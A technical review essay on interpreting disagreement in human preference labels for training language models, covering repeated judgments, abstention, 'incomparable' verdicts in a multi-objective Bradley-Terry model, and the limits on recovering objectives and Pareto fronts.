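When half of all labels favor answer A and half favor answer B, the pooled labels on that pair can't show why. Everyone may be judging noisily, so that the same person could answer either way on another day. Two groups may have firm and opposite preferences. Or people may have no preference and click at random because the form requires an answer. A developer would average over the noise in the first case, adapt answers to the user in the second, and ask a better question in the third. Developers can find out which case it is by asking the same people again and letting them decline to choose.

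### Three quantities behind one split

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota assume that an annotator who sees A and B may prefer A, prefer B or have no strict preference. Each annotator has stable probabilities for these three responses. Let *m* be the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B, and let *a* be the probability of having no strict preference. Three quantities then describe the population:

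- The average direction μ is the average of *m*. It is 1 if everyone always prefers A and −1 if everyone always prefers B.
- Persistent disagreement τ is the variance of *m* across people. It is 0 if everyone has the same *m*, however noisy they are, and 1 if half always prefer A and half always prefer B.
- The undecided share α is the average of *a*.

None of these definitions involves rewards or the Bradley-Terry model. If the form forces a choice, the model assumes that undecided people flip a fair coin. A then wins a share (1 + μ)/2 of the labels, so unlimited pooled labels identify μ. They leave the other two quantities anywhere in the region where neither is negative and

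$$|\mu|+\alpha\le 1,\qquad \mu^2+\tau+\alpha\le 1.$$

Nobody can lean towards an answer more often than they have a preference, so |*m*| is at most 1 − *a*. Averaging this over people gives the limit on α. Since *m*² is never larger than |*m*|, the average of *m*² is at most 1 − α, and subtracting μ² gives the limit on τ. Saravanan and colleagues also construct a population for every point in the region, so no tighter limits are possible.

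Suppose A wins 70% of the labels, so μ is 0.4. Everyone might prefer A 70% of the time, in which case τ and α are both zero. Or 70% of people might always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, in which case τ is 0.84. It could also be that 40% always prefer A and the other 60% have no preference, so nobody prefers B even though it gets 30% of the labels.

An even split leaves the most room, with any α and τ that add up to at most 1. The three corners of this region are the three cases from the start of this section:

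| Population | Pooled labels | Same person gives two different answers | Abstains if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges at random | 50/50 | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm, opposite groups | 50/50 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50/50 | 50% | 100% |

If the right decision differs between two of these populations, any rule based only on pooled labels is wrong at least half the time for one of them, no matter how many labels the developer has.

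### Asking the same person twice

The last two columns of the table show how to tell the populations apart. Let *D*_diff be the probability that two people drawn at random from the pool disagree about a pair, and *D*_same the probability that one person gives different answers on two occasions. Then

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{diff}}-D_{\text{same}}).$$

To see why, write each label as 1 for A and −1 for B. Two labels disagree with probability (1 − *p*)/2, where *p* is their average product. For two random people, *p* is μ². For one person answering twice, *p* is the average of *m*², which equals μ² + τ.

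In the first example of a divided pair, the helpfulness annotator prefers A to B 73% of the time and the safety annotator 27% of the time. Imagine a large pool with equal numbers of both kinds. Each person's two answers differ 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). Two random people disagree 39% of the time if they are of the same kind and 61% of the time if they are not, which averages 50%. Twice the gap between 50% and 39% gives a persistent disagreement of about 0.21. The same calculation works for other pairs:

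| Pair | Two random people disagree | Same person disagrees | Persistent disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50.0% | 39.3% | 0.21 |
| A and C | 50.0% | 21.0% | 0.58 |
| D and A | 42.7% | 35.5% | 0.15 |
| D and B | 39.3% | 39.3% | 0 |

People often disagree about D and B, but all of that disagreement is noise because both kinds of annotator see the same difference between the two answers.

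When asked twice to compare A and B, the balanced annotator, who weighs helpfulness and safety equally, changes their answer 50% of the time, compared with 39% in the divided pool. By the usual standards of a statistical test, about 170 people answering twice are enough to detect this difference, whereas the first example needed roughly four thousand pooled labels.

The formula overestimates the true value if the developer never compares a person with themselves. With *n* people, the estimate is too high by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1), which hardly matters in a large pool. If the pool contains only two people, they disagree 61% of the time, and the formula gives twice the true value.

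Persistent disagreement also measures choices rather than rewards. If every annotator became twice as noisy, it would fall from 0.21 to 0.06 for A and B, even though the annotators' rewards stayed the same.

### Letting people decline to choose

Repeated answers alone can't distinguish noise from indecision. The rates of 50% and 39% for A and B would also arise if 21% of people had firm but opposing preferences and the other 79% had no preference and clicked at random. To rule this out, the developer has to let people abstain. The share who abstain is α, and the share choosing A minus the share choosing B is μ. But a single round of answers with abstention leaves τ anywhere between 0 and 1 − α − μ², so the developer needs both repeated answers and abstention to identify α, μ and τ.

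If people can abstain on both occasions and 30% of answers are abstentions, repeating the question shows whether the same 30% of people always abstain or everyone abstains 30% of the time. It also shows whether people who abstain more often tend to prefer one of the answers when they do choose.

Indecision is common in surveys. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people answered the same political questions months apart. On several issues, many of the answers were close to random. Later research found that adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes the distribution of answers. Some people without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. If they still do so when they can abstain, the abstention rate will understate the share of people who are undecided.

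Forced answers can also hide a bias. Suppose half of all annotators are undecided, the rest are evenly split, and undecided people pick the answer shown first 70% of the time. If A always comes first, it wins 60% of the labels, although as many people prefer B as prefer A. Saravanan and colleagues show that when the size of such a bias is unknown, pooled labels don't even identify the average direction. Randomizing the order removes this bias, but not a habit of picking the longer answer when in doubt. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tested for a preference for the first or second answer and found none. But it found that annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with others more often, which suggests that some disagreement comes from indecision.

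An abstention may mean that the answers are equally good, or that the annotator can't compare them or refuses to judge. The undecided share combines all three cases, so telling them apart requires a separate button for each.

### When the second answer depends on the first

The formula for persistent disagreement assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their stable probabilities are fixed. This assumption fails if people remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which makes noise look like firm conviction. If the balanced annotator copied their first answer just 21% of the time, their two answers on A and B would differ 39% of the time instead of 50%, the same rate as in the divided pool. If everyone copied every first answer, an evenly split vote would always give a persistent disagreement of 1.

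A longer gap between the two questions makes people less likely to copy their first answer, but gives them more time to change their minds. Real changes of opinion make people disagree with their own earlier answers more often, so persistent disagreement between people looks smaller than it is.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called an answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%), which is hard to distinguish from a coin flip. The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer much better. These results suggest a lot of noise, but how much of the disagreement is persistent also depends on how often different people disagree about the same pairs.

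AI judges don't remember earlier runs unless a developer includes them in the prompt, so it is easier to make their repeated verdicts independent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two AI judges repeatedly on 29 tasks and found that, on average, about 14% of their verdicts changed. The rate varied widely between tasks. Many had no changes, while eight per judge had rates above 20%, so a single noise level for all pairs would describe these judges badly. Repeating a judge's verdict also measures only that judge's noise, not whether people disagree.

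### A synthetic test

Saravanan and colleagues tested their method on 360 simulated questions in three equal groups: mostly noise, high persistent disagreement, and many undecided people. All three groups had the same set of average directions, so pooled labels could not distinguish them. Each question had 512 pooled labels, plus 2 to 64 repeated pairs of answers and the same number of answers with abstention allowed. The task was to decide whether to average over the noise, personalize, or ask for more information.

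With pooled labels alone, the rule did no better than chance. With repeats added, it identified the questions with persistent disagreement but classified undecided people as noise. With abstention allowed instead, it identified the undecided group but could not reliably tell the other two apart. It reliably recovered all three groups only when repeats and abstention were combined.

The experiment tests the mathematics but not the assumptions. The researchers generated every answer from their own model, which guaranteed that repeated answers were independent and that simulated people who were undecided chose either option with equal probability. They used no human participants and did not train a reward model.

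Collecting enough repeats is also a practical problem. With 100 people answering twice about A and B, the standard error of τ is about 0.1, half the size of τ. Even with 64 repeats, a question from the mostly-noise group would appear to need personalization about 15% of the time. The published guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated pairs, 61,000 pooled labels and 960 answers with abstention to classify one question correctly with 95% probability when both τ and α are at least 0.1 from the thresholds. These numbers come from worst-case bounds, so fewer would usually be enough, but a developer with thousands of prompts could still collect repeats for only a sample of them.

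### Why annotators disagree in real datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why annotators disagreed in two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer separately, and the researchers inferred preferences from the scores. After the researchers set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

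The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
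| Refusing because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. The table gives this some support, because matters of style are much more common than errors. But the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, and the analysis doesn't include repeated judgments by the same people. Someone who chose the longer answer might have chosen the shorter one a week later. Repeated judgments would show how much of the disagreement about length is a stable difference in taste.

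Repeating comparisons would not show whether a stable disagreement reflects different values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If each applies their own meaning consistently, their disagreement will persist. Clearer instructions might remove it, whereas a developer who personalized answers would be adapting to three interpretations of one word. Disagreement can also persist because an annotator repeatedly misses the same kind of factual error.

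Annotators' consistency still affects what a dataset appears to show. In two datasets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If these annotators were only adding unbiased noise, removing them should not shift the averages that much. They may interpret the scale differently or hold different views, in which case excluding them removes opinions as well as noise.

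Standard reward models don't distinguish agreement from disagreement. Zhang and colleagues expected smaller predicted reward gaps on pairs where people strongly disagreed, so they used gap size to identify those pairs. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, where guessing scores 0.5. Models that predicted a range of rewards for each answer scored between 0.55 and 0.65. An AI judge picked a winner in 74% of the disputed MultiPref pairs, compared with 73% of the pairs on which people agreed. If developers replace human annotators with such a judge, the new labels can look decisive where people are divided.

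### Patterns across several pairs

Developers without repeated labels can look for patterns across different pairs. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) uses such patterns to separate differences in taste from noise that varies because some pairs are harder to compare. In an experiment with snacks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. If one person's preferences produced these rates, the rate for KitKat over fruit snacks should be the highest, because that pair has the largest gap in value. It may be lower because KitKat and fruit snacks are hard to compare.

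But the same rates could come from four groups of people who never make errors:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |

Other patterns do rule out one of the explanations. Say X beats Y 90% of the time, Y beats Z 90% of the time, and X beats Z only 60% of the time. If people never erred, 10% would prefer Y to X and 10% would prefer Z to Y, so at least 80% would prefer X to Z. Si shows that differences in taste can't explain these rates even if people do err, as long as their error rates depend only on differences in value. Some comparisons must then be harder than others. In the snack experiment and another on judging images, differences in taste explained the data better than varying difficulty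 did. We can't tell from this result how much of the split on any one pair is noise.

### Counting preferences when choices contain errors

Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, asks how many distinct preferences lie behind a set of inconsistent choices. Each preference is a ranking of all the options, and a choice counts as explained if at least one of the rankings puts the chosen option first among those available. Using a single ranking treats every remaining inconsistency as an error. Adding rankings until they explain everything treats every error as a preference. Liang's method chooses the number *k* that minimizes

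$$k+\lambda\,\varepsilon_k,$$

where ε*ₖ* is the number of choices that the best *k* rankings leave unexplained. Another ranking is worth adding if it explains more than 1/λ further choices.

In one of Liang's examples, diners usually prefer dishes that are easy to cook. When frog legs are on the menu, the diners take this as a sign of a good chef and prefer difficult dishes. They also make occasional errors. The best single ranking explains 47% of their choices, two explain 93%, and a third adds about 3 percentage points. The sharp drop in improvement after the second ranking suggests two preferences plus noise.

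Liang also reanalyzed the milk purchases of 500 Danish households. One ranking leaves 179 purchases unexplained, two leave 79, and five explain all of them. An analyst who expects errors in about 5% of purchases would require each ranking to explain at least 25 additional purchases, and would stop at three rankings. The additional purchases explained by the fourth and fifth are too few to distinguish from errors.

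The method finds the exact number of preferences, with a probability that approaches 100% as data accumulate, if errors are rare and the preferences differ enough in the observed choices. Let *p* be the maximum error rate, *K* the true number of preferences and *n* the number of choices. Let *d* measure how often the data contain separate groups of *K* choices that no fewer than *K* rankings could explain. The analyst must set 1/λ between

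$$p\,n \qquad\text{and}\qquad d\,(1-p)^K n.$$

Such a value exists only if *p* is below *d*(1 − *p*)*ᴷ*. Since *d* is at most 1/*K*, the error rate must be below about 27% with two preferences and below about 11% with five. Even without errors, the method fails if people never act on one of the preferences or if the menus never include options on which the preferences differ.

The method also can't find more than two preferences from pairwise labels, because any ranking and its reverse together explain every possible label. Suppose A and B split the labels evenly, so that one ranking explains half of them and its reverse explains the rest. An analyst who expects 5% errors will find two preferences, while one who allows for 50% will find one. The analyst wanted to learn whether the split reflects noise or conflict, but the answer depends on the error rate they assume. Choices among three or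 more options can reveal more preferences.

Knowing the number of preferences is usually not enough to recover them. Liang proves that for any set of three or more rankings, another set of the same size explains the choices equally well. Two rankings can be recovered only if the top option in each is the bottom option in the other. If the data also record the context of each choice, such as the type of person choosing, the method can recover the rankings under further conditions, including enough observations from each context.

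## Letting annotators answer "incomparable"

An annotator who declines to choose between two outputs may be undecided, or may see clearly that each is better in a different way. Drago and colleagues add a separate option for the second case, so the annotator can judge the first output better than the second, worse, equal, or incomparable. Under their model, unlimited verdicts from one annotator come close to identifying two objectives, which overall labels cannot do. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives still fit the same verdicts.

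### Conflict as a reason not to choose

Standard utility theory assumes completeness, meaning that a person who compares two options always prefers one or is indifferent. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a version without this assumption, which he thought was perhaps the most questionable of the theory's axioms, even as a standard for ideal choices. In a correction to that paper, Aumann (1964) withdrew one theorem as first stated but showed that it holds when a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

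Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, represents incomplete preferences by several utilities, provided the preferences are not too incomplete. The person prefers an option only if all the utilities agree. If we treat each utility as an objective, a clear preference means one option Pareto-dominates the other, and "incomparable" means the objectives conflict.

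Treating "incomparable" as a tie would lose information. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three programs and three tests. The first program passes tests 1 and 2, the second passes only test 3, and the third passes only test 1. The second program is incomparable with both of the others. If it were tied with both, the first and third programs would have to be tied too, although the first passes every test that the third does and one more.

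Yamashita and colleagues train language models only on pairs in which one output dominates the other, and leave incomparable pairs unordered. In all 15 runs on a small programming task, their method reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program, after about 100,000 attempts on average. Training on the share of tests passed reached that level in only 7 of 15 runs within 512,000 attempts. But the developer already knows the tests, so incomparable pairs add no information about what the objectives are. Drago and colleagues start without the objectives' rewards and try to learn them from the verdicts.

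Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found in 1992 that people put off decisions more often when the options conflict more. A 2022 study by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that people who could defer a choice were more consistent than people who had to choose. But Ravi Dhar found in 1997 that people also defer when options are about equally attractive, so annotators need separate options for "equal" and "incomparable".

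Annotators may also answer "incomparable" because a request is ambiguous or they lack information. Drago and colleagues set these reasons aside and model only conflict.

### The four scores

Their model, the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model, gives each verdict a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Write δ*ⱼ* for the first output's lead over the second on objective *j*, and δ̄ for the average lead across the *d* objectives. The scores are

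$$
\begin{aligned}
h_{\text{better}}&=\tfrac12\sum_j\delta_j, & h_{\text{worse}}&=-\tfrac12\sum_j\delta_j,\\
h_{\text{equal}}&=\alpha, & h_{\text{incomparable}}&=\gamma\sqrt{\sum_j(\delta_j-\bar\delta)^2}+\beta.
\end{aligned}
$$

The scores for "better" and "worse" depend only on the total lead, while the score for "incomparable" depends on the spread. The spread is the square root in the last formula, and it is zero when the lead is the same on every objective. γ sets how strongly the annotator reacts to spread, while α and β set how readily the annotator answers "equal" and "incomparable" in general. The model has no separate weights for the objectives, so if an annotator cares three times as much about safety, the safety rewards are three times as large.

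Take the answers A, B, C and D from the earlier examples, with helpfulness and safety rewards of (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 2). With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model predicts these verdicts:

| Pair | Leads on helpfulness and safety | Total | Spread | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1, −1 | 0 | 1.41 | 18% | 18% | 29% | 36% |
| A against C | 2, −2 | 0 | 2.83 | 13% | 13% | 21% | 53% |
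| D against A | 0, 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 40% | 5% | 24% | 30% |
| D against B | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 47% | 6% | 29% | 17% |

Overall labels could not distinguish an annotator who thinks A and C trade off two objectives from one who thinks they are equally good. When annotators can answer "incomparable", they do so far more often for A and C than for A and B, although both pairs have a total of zero.

The annotator calls D and A incomparable 30% of the time, even though D is as helpful as A and safer. Spread measures how unequal the leads are, whether or not they are in opposite directions.

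With a single objective, the spread is always zero. Also removing the "incomparable" option gives Roger Davidson's 1970 extension of Bradley-Terry to ties, and removing "equal" as well leaves the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With any number of objectives, the verdicts "better" and "worse" on their own still follow the Bradley-Terry formula for the total. If the model is right, developers who discard incomparable pairs, as Christiano and colleagues did, can therefore still learn the total correctly and lose only the information about conflict.

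### Why the loss cannot be convex

To fit a model of this kind, a developer minimizes a loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each observed verdict. Fitting is easy when the loss is a convex function of the leads, which rules out separate valleys. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is convex. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model can have a convex loss and also meet three basic requirements:

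- "Better" is the most likely verdict when the first output is far ahead on every objective, and "worse" when it is far behind on every one.
- "Equal" is the most likely verdict when there is no difference on any objective.
- "Incomparable" is the most likely verdict when large leads point in opposite directions.

The proof follows the leads (*x*, −*x*) as *x* runs from very negative to very positive. "Incomparable" is the most likely of the four verdicts at both ends, so its probability there is above one quarter and its loss stays bounded. A convex function that is bounded along a whole line must be constant, so "incomparable" has the same probability *p* everywhere on the line. In the middle, "equal" must be more likely than "incomparable", so *p* is below one half.

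"Equal" has a probability above *p* in the middle and below *p* at the ends. With a convex loss, this is possible only if its probability falls to zero at both ends. At the ends, "better" and "worse" then share the remaining 1 − *p*. Neither can exceed *p*, so each has a positive probability at both ends, and by the same argument each is constant along the line. The probability of "equal" is therefore constant too. Since it is zero at the ends, it is also zero in the middle, where "equal" was supposed to be the most likely verdict.

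If an annotator calls two answers incomparable, the first may be more helpful and less safe, or less helpful and safer. Both explanations fit the label well, but the point halfway between them, where the answers don't differ in helpfulness or safety, fits badly. The loss therefore has two low regions separated by higher values.

### What the verdicts identify

Drago and colleagues assume that each objective's reward is a weighted sum of *k* known features of an output. For our answers, the features might be the numbers of correct facts and safety warnings. A might have two facts and no warnings, B one of each, C no facts and two warnings, and D two of each.

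For a given pair, we can then recover three quantities from the probabilities of the verdicts:

$$
\log\frac{P_{\text{better}}}{P_{\text{worse}}}=\text{total},\qquad
\log\frac{P_{\text{equal}}}{\sqrt{P_{\text{better}}P_{\text{worse}}}}=\alpha,\qquad
\log\frac{P_{\text{incomparable}}}{\sqrt{P_{\text{better}}P_{\text{worse}}}}=\gamma\times\text{spread}+\beta.
$$

The last quantity is 0.71 for A against B and 1.41 for A against C. A and C differ twice as much as A and B on both features, so their spread is also twice as large. The difference between 1.41 and 0.71 is therefore γ times the spread for A and B, which leaves β = 0.

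This step relies on one of the theorem's two conditions on the comparisons. Annotators must judge two pairs where the second pair's feature differences equal the first's multiplied by a number other than 1 or −1. Otherwise, the developer cannot separate a general readiness to say "incomparable" from the effect of conflict. A pair of outputs with identical features also satisfies this condition, because it has no spread.

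The other condition is that the pairs must be varied enough to determine how the spread depends on the features. The square of the spread is a quadratic function of the feature differences, with *k*(*k* + 1)/2 unknown coefficients, so annotators must judge at least that many different pairs. Two features require 3 pairs and ten require 55. A typical language model's embeddings, with 4,096 numbers each, would require about 8.4 million pairs, whereas a linear Bradley-Terry reward would need 4,096. The full set of pairs among our four answers meets both conditions.

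With two objectives, the spread is the gap between the two leads, divided by √2. If the developer knows that γ is 0.5, they can work out from the verdicts that the gap is 2 for A against B, 2 for D against A, and 0 for D against B. The verdicts don't directly show which objective has the larger lead. But on each objective, D's lead over B is its lead over A plus A's lead over B, so the first two gaps must cancel. If A beats B on the first objective, D must beat A on the second. With the totals, this gives leads of (1, −1) for A over B and (0, 2) for D over A, which are the true values. The only other solution swaps the two objectives throughout, so the developer cannot tell from the verdicts which one is helpfulness.

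### The unknown scale of conflict

In practice, the developer doesn't know γ. An annotator who sees large conflicts and reacts weakly to them gives the same verdicts as one who sees small conflicts and reacts strongly. Drago and colleagues therefore choose a value for γ. The totals stay correct, but the gaps between objectives are all scaled by the same factor *c*, the true γ divided by the chosen one.

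Suppose there is also an answer E that is slightly more helpful than A but quite dangerous.

| Answer | True rewards | γ set to twice its true value | γ set to half its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 | 3, −1 |
| C | 0, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 | −1, 3 |
| D | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| E | 2.5, −2 | 1.38, −0.88 | 4.75, −4.25 |

All three versions predict the same verdicts, but they have different Pareto fronts. In the middle column, A seems better than E on both objectives, although E is really more helpful. In the last column, A seems more helpful than D, although the two are equally helpful.

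One outside fact about a single pair would determine the scale. If the developer learns that D and A are equally helpful, D's total lead of 2 must come entirely from safety. The gap is then 2 and the spread is 1.41. Since γ times the spread is 0.71, γ must be 0.5. The same fact shows which of the two objectives is safety.

### Three or more objectives

Suppose the objectives are helpfulness, safety and clarity. In one pair, the first output leads the second by (3, 0, 0), so it dominates. In another pair, the leads are (−1, 2, 2), which is a conflict because the first output is less helpful but safer and clearer. Both sets of leads add up to 3, so the average lead is 1 in each pair. The deviations from that average are (2, −1, −1) and (−2, 1, 1), so both pairs have a spread of √6, or about 2.45.

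The model uses only the total and the spread, so it predicts the same verdicts for both pairs. With the same α, β and γ as before, the annotator says "better" 46% of the time, "worse" 2%, "equal" 17% and "incomparable" 35%.

We can apply the same change to every output by subtracting each objective from two thirds of that output's total reward. Each output's total stays the same, and its objectives' deviations from their average only change sign, so its spread stays the same too. The new objectives therefore fit every verdict perfectly, but they may show a conflict in pairs where one output truly dominates, or show one output dominating in pairs that truly involve a conflict.

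Reversing the deviations is one of infinitely many such changes. Three deviations that add up to zero can be drawn as an arrow in a plane, and the spread is the length of the arrow. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle doesn't change their lengths, so every angle gives another set of objectives that fits. One of these rotations turns the leads (3, 0, 0) into roughly (2.73, −0.73, 1). With two objectives, the arrows lie on a line, so the only possible change is to reverse them, which swaps the objectives.

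By the full theorem, two sets of rewards predict the same verdicts exactly when they have the same α, β and totals, and their deviations differ only by the factor *c* and a rotation or reflection. With overall labels alone, any invertible remix of the objectives fits if the weights change to match. The "incomparable" verdicts rule out most of these remixes, but not the rotations. A pair known to differ on only one objective would determine *c* and the angle of rotation, leaving only a possible swap of the other two objectives.

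Drago and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with two and three objectives on a GridWorld, a simulated grid that an agent crosses square by square. The simulation can confirm the mathematics, but it cannot show whether people answer "incomparable" when their objectives conflict.

Drago and colleagues assume throughout that the developer knows the number of objectives, for instance because the instructions name them. The verdicts do not determine this number. Even with unlimited verdicts, a developer could rule out a number that is too small but not one that is too large. For example, any two objectives can be replaced by three: a third of their total, that third plus half their gap, and that third minus half their gap. The three have the same total and spread as the original two for every pair, so the predicted verdicts stay the same, even though D's leads over A change from (0, 2) to (0.67,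 −0.33, 1.67) and D no longer dominates A. Drago and colleagues suggest choosing the number of objectives by how well each version predicts verdicts left out of training, but these two versions always predict equally well.

### How many verdicts are enough

The first estimation bound concerns predicted verdicts. Let *N* be the number of verdicts, *R* a limit on the size of the model's parameters, and Λ a limit on how much the features of two outputs can differ. If the developer finds the best possible fit, then with probability at least 1 − *q* the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted verdicts is at most about

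$$R\,\Lambda\, d^{3/2}\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/q)}{N}},$$

ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes about four times as many verdicts. If people's verdicts don't follow the model, the same bound applies to how much worse the fit is than the best that the model could achieve.

The guarantee is loose. With two objectives, two features, and *R* and Λ as small as the theorem allows, a million verdicts ensure with 95% probability only that the divergence is at most about 0.07. That is roughly the error of predicting 50% for an event that happens 69% of the time. Real fits would usually be much better than this worst case.

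Learning accurate rewards takes more data than making accurate predictions. For two or three objectives, Drago and colleagues bound the error in the totals by a multiple of the square root of the divergence. Halving that bound requires cutting the divergence to a quarter, which takes about 16 times as many verdicts. The multiple is large if some verdict is very rare on a pair that annotators judge, or if the pairs barely cover some of the features.

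Because the loss is not convex, a standard fitting procedure may also stop at a local minimum that isn't the global one. The error bound that covers every local minimum has an extra term proportional to the share of "incomparable" verdicts, and this term doesn't shrink with more data. The verdicts that carry the information about conflict therefore also make the model hard to fit. With two objectives, the extra error comes only from incomparable pairs where the fitted model is wrong about which objective favors which output.

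With two objectives, the developer can avoid this error. The loss becomes convex once the developer specifies which objective favors the first output in each incomparable pair. Only some combinations of these choices are consistent with rewards that are linear in the features, so the developer can solve a convex problem for each of those combinations and keep the best solution. With 100 incomparable pairs, there are at most 100 problems for two features and 4,951 for three, but about two trillion for ten. Whether an efficient method exists for three objectives is an open question.

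### Guarantees for the Pareto front

A developer can train policies for different trade-offs by maximizing weighted sums of the learned rewards. The policy for equal weights is always correct, because it depends only on their total. For other weights, the guarantees assume that the developer has set γ at or above its true value.

With two objectives, every trade-off chosen with the learned rewards is then also optimal for some trade-off between the true ones. But the policies may not cover the whole front. A learned weight of *w* on the first objective acts as a true weight of

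$$\tfrac12+c\,\big(w-\tfrac12\big).$$

If the developer sets γ to twice its true value, *c* is one half, and the true weights range only from 0.25 to 0.75. E is the best of answers A, C and E only for a user who gives helpfulness a weight above 0.8, so this developer would never offer it. γ must be exactly right for the policies to cover every trade-off that weighted sums can reach.

With three objectives, rotation can turn a positive weight into a negative one. Suppose γ is correct but the learned objectives are the ones with reversed deviations. A developer who maximizes only the third learned objective is then maximizing two thirds of the first true objective, plus two thirds of the second, minus one third of the third. An output with true rewards of (2, 2, 10) scores −0.67, while an output with true rewards of (0, 0, 0) scores 0, even though the first output is better on every objective.

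Drago and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of failure. No other policy can beat the chosen one by more than *B*/4 on all three objectives at once, where *B* is the largest range over which any true objective can vary. They also give an example showing that this limit cannot be lowered.

With *d* objectives, any weights less than 1/√(*d*(*d* − 1)) from equal weights produce a policy on the true Pareto front. This distance is 0.41 for three objectives, which covers about 60% of all possible weights but none that give one objective more than two thirds of the total. It falls to 0.29 for four objectives and 0.11 for ten. Even within this distance, the developer doesn't know which true trade-off a given set of learned weights represents, so a user who asks for more safety may get more clarity instead.

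### A conjectured limit on four verdicts

Drago and colleagues conjecture that having only four verdicts limits how many objectives anyone can recover satisfactorily, whatever the model. They reason that two verdicts identify one reward, so four should identify more, but not arbitrarily many. Counting the probabilities for a single pair seems to support this, since four probabilities that sum to one contain only three independent numbers. In their model, one of these gives α, which is the same for all pairs, so only two are left to describe the leads on all the objectives.

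They also point out that their model behaves sensibly only with two or three objectives. We would expect "better" to be more likely than "incomparable" whenever one output dominates. With four objectives, no value of γ meets both this expectation and the requirement that large conflicts make "incomparable" the most likely verdict. If an output leads by 1 on one objective and ties on the other three, half its total is 0.5 and its spread is 0.87, so γ must be below 0.58 for "better" to be more likely. If it leads by 1 on three objectives and trails by 1 on the fourth, half its total is 1 and its spread is 1.73, so γ must be above 0.58 for "incomparable" to be the most likely.

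Both arguments depend on describing the leads by their total and spread, and Drago and colleagues attribute the second problem to that choice. Different pairs can also constrain one another, as they did when D, A and B determined which objective was ahead, so counting the numbers for a single pair isn't conclusive.

A different model with the same four verdicts has no such limit. Suppose an annotator says "better" or "worse" when one output dominates, "equal" when all the differences are tiny, and "incomparable" when the objectives clearly conflict, but gives a random verdict one time in ten. This annotator meets all three basic requirements. Leads of (3, 0, 0) mostly draw "better", for example, and leads of (−1, 2, 2) mostly draw "incomparable". The most common verdict on each pair shows whether one output dominates the other, so unlimited verdicts identify the Pareto front of the compared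 outputs for any number of objectives, apart from tiny differences. The conjecture therefore can't hold for every model with four verdicts, though it may still hold for a narrower class, such as models in which probabilities change smoothly with the leads.

### Order dimension

Even if the verdicts reveal exactly which outputs dominate which, it can be hard to work out how many objectives are behind them. The order dimension of a pattern of dominance is the smallest number of objectives that can reproduce it. Felsner, Mustață and Pergel (2015), in *The Complexity of the Partial Order Dimension Problem*, give two equivalent definitions. The first is the smallest number of complete rankings such that one item dominates another exactly when it is higher in every ranking. The second is the smallest number of scores each item needs so that one item dominates another exactly when none of its scores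 is lower than the other's corresponding score.

Many incomparable pairs do not imply many objectives. If a hundred outputs are all incomparable with one another, two objectives are enough, because one objective can rank them in any order and the other in reverse. Our four answers also have an order dimension of two.

Explaining the comparisons among six outputs can require three objectives. Suppose three of the outputs are specialists, one only helpful, one only safe and one only clear. The other three each lack a different one of these qualities and have the other two. Each specialist is then worse than the two outputs that share its quality and incomparable with the one that lacks it.

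Two objectives cannot reproduce this pattern. Call the helpful and safe specialists H and S, and the outputs that lack those qualities "not-H" and "not-S". H must beat not-H on some objective, and S must beat not-S on some objective. If these were the same objective, then on it H would be above not-H, not-H would be at least as good as S, S would be above not-S, and not-S would be at least as good as H, so H would be above itself. The same argument applies to any two specialists, so each needs its own objective. With *n* specialists and *n* outputs that each lack one quality, the order dimension is *n*.

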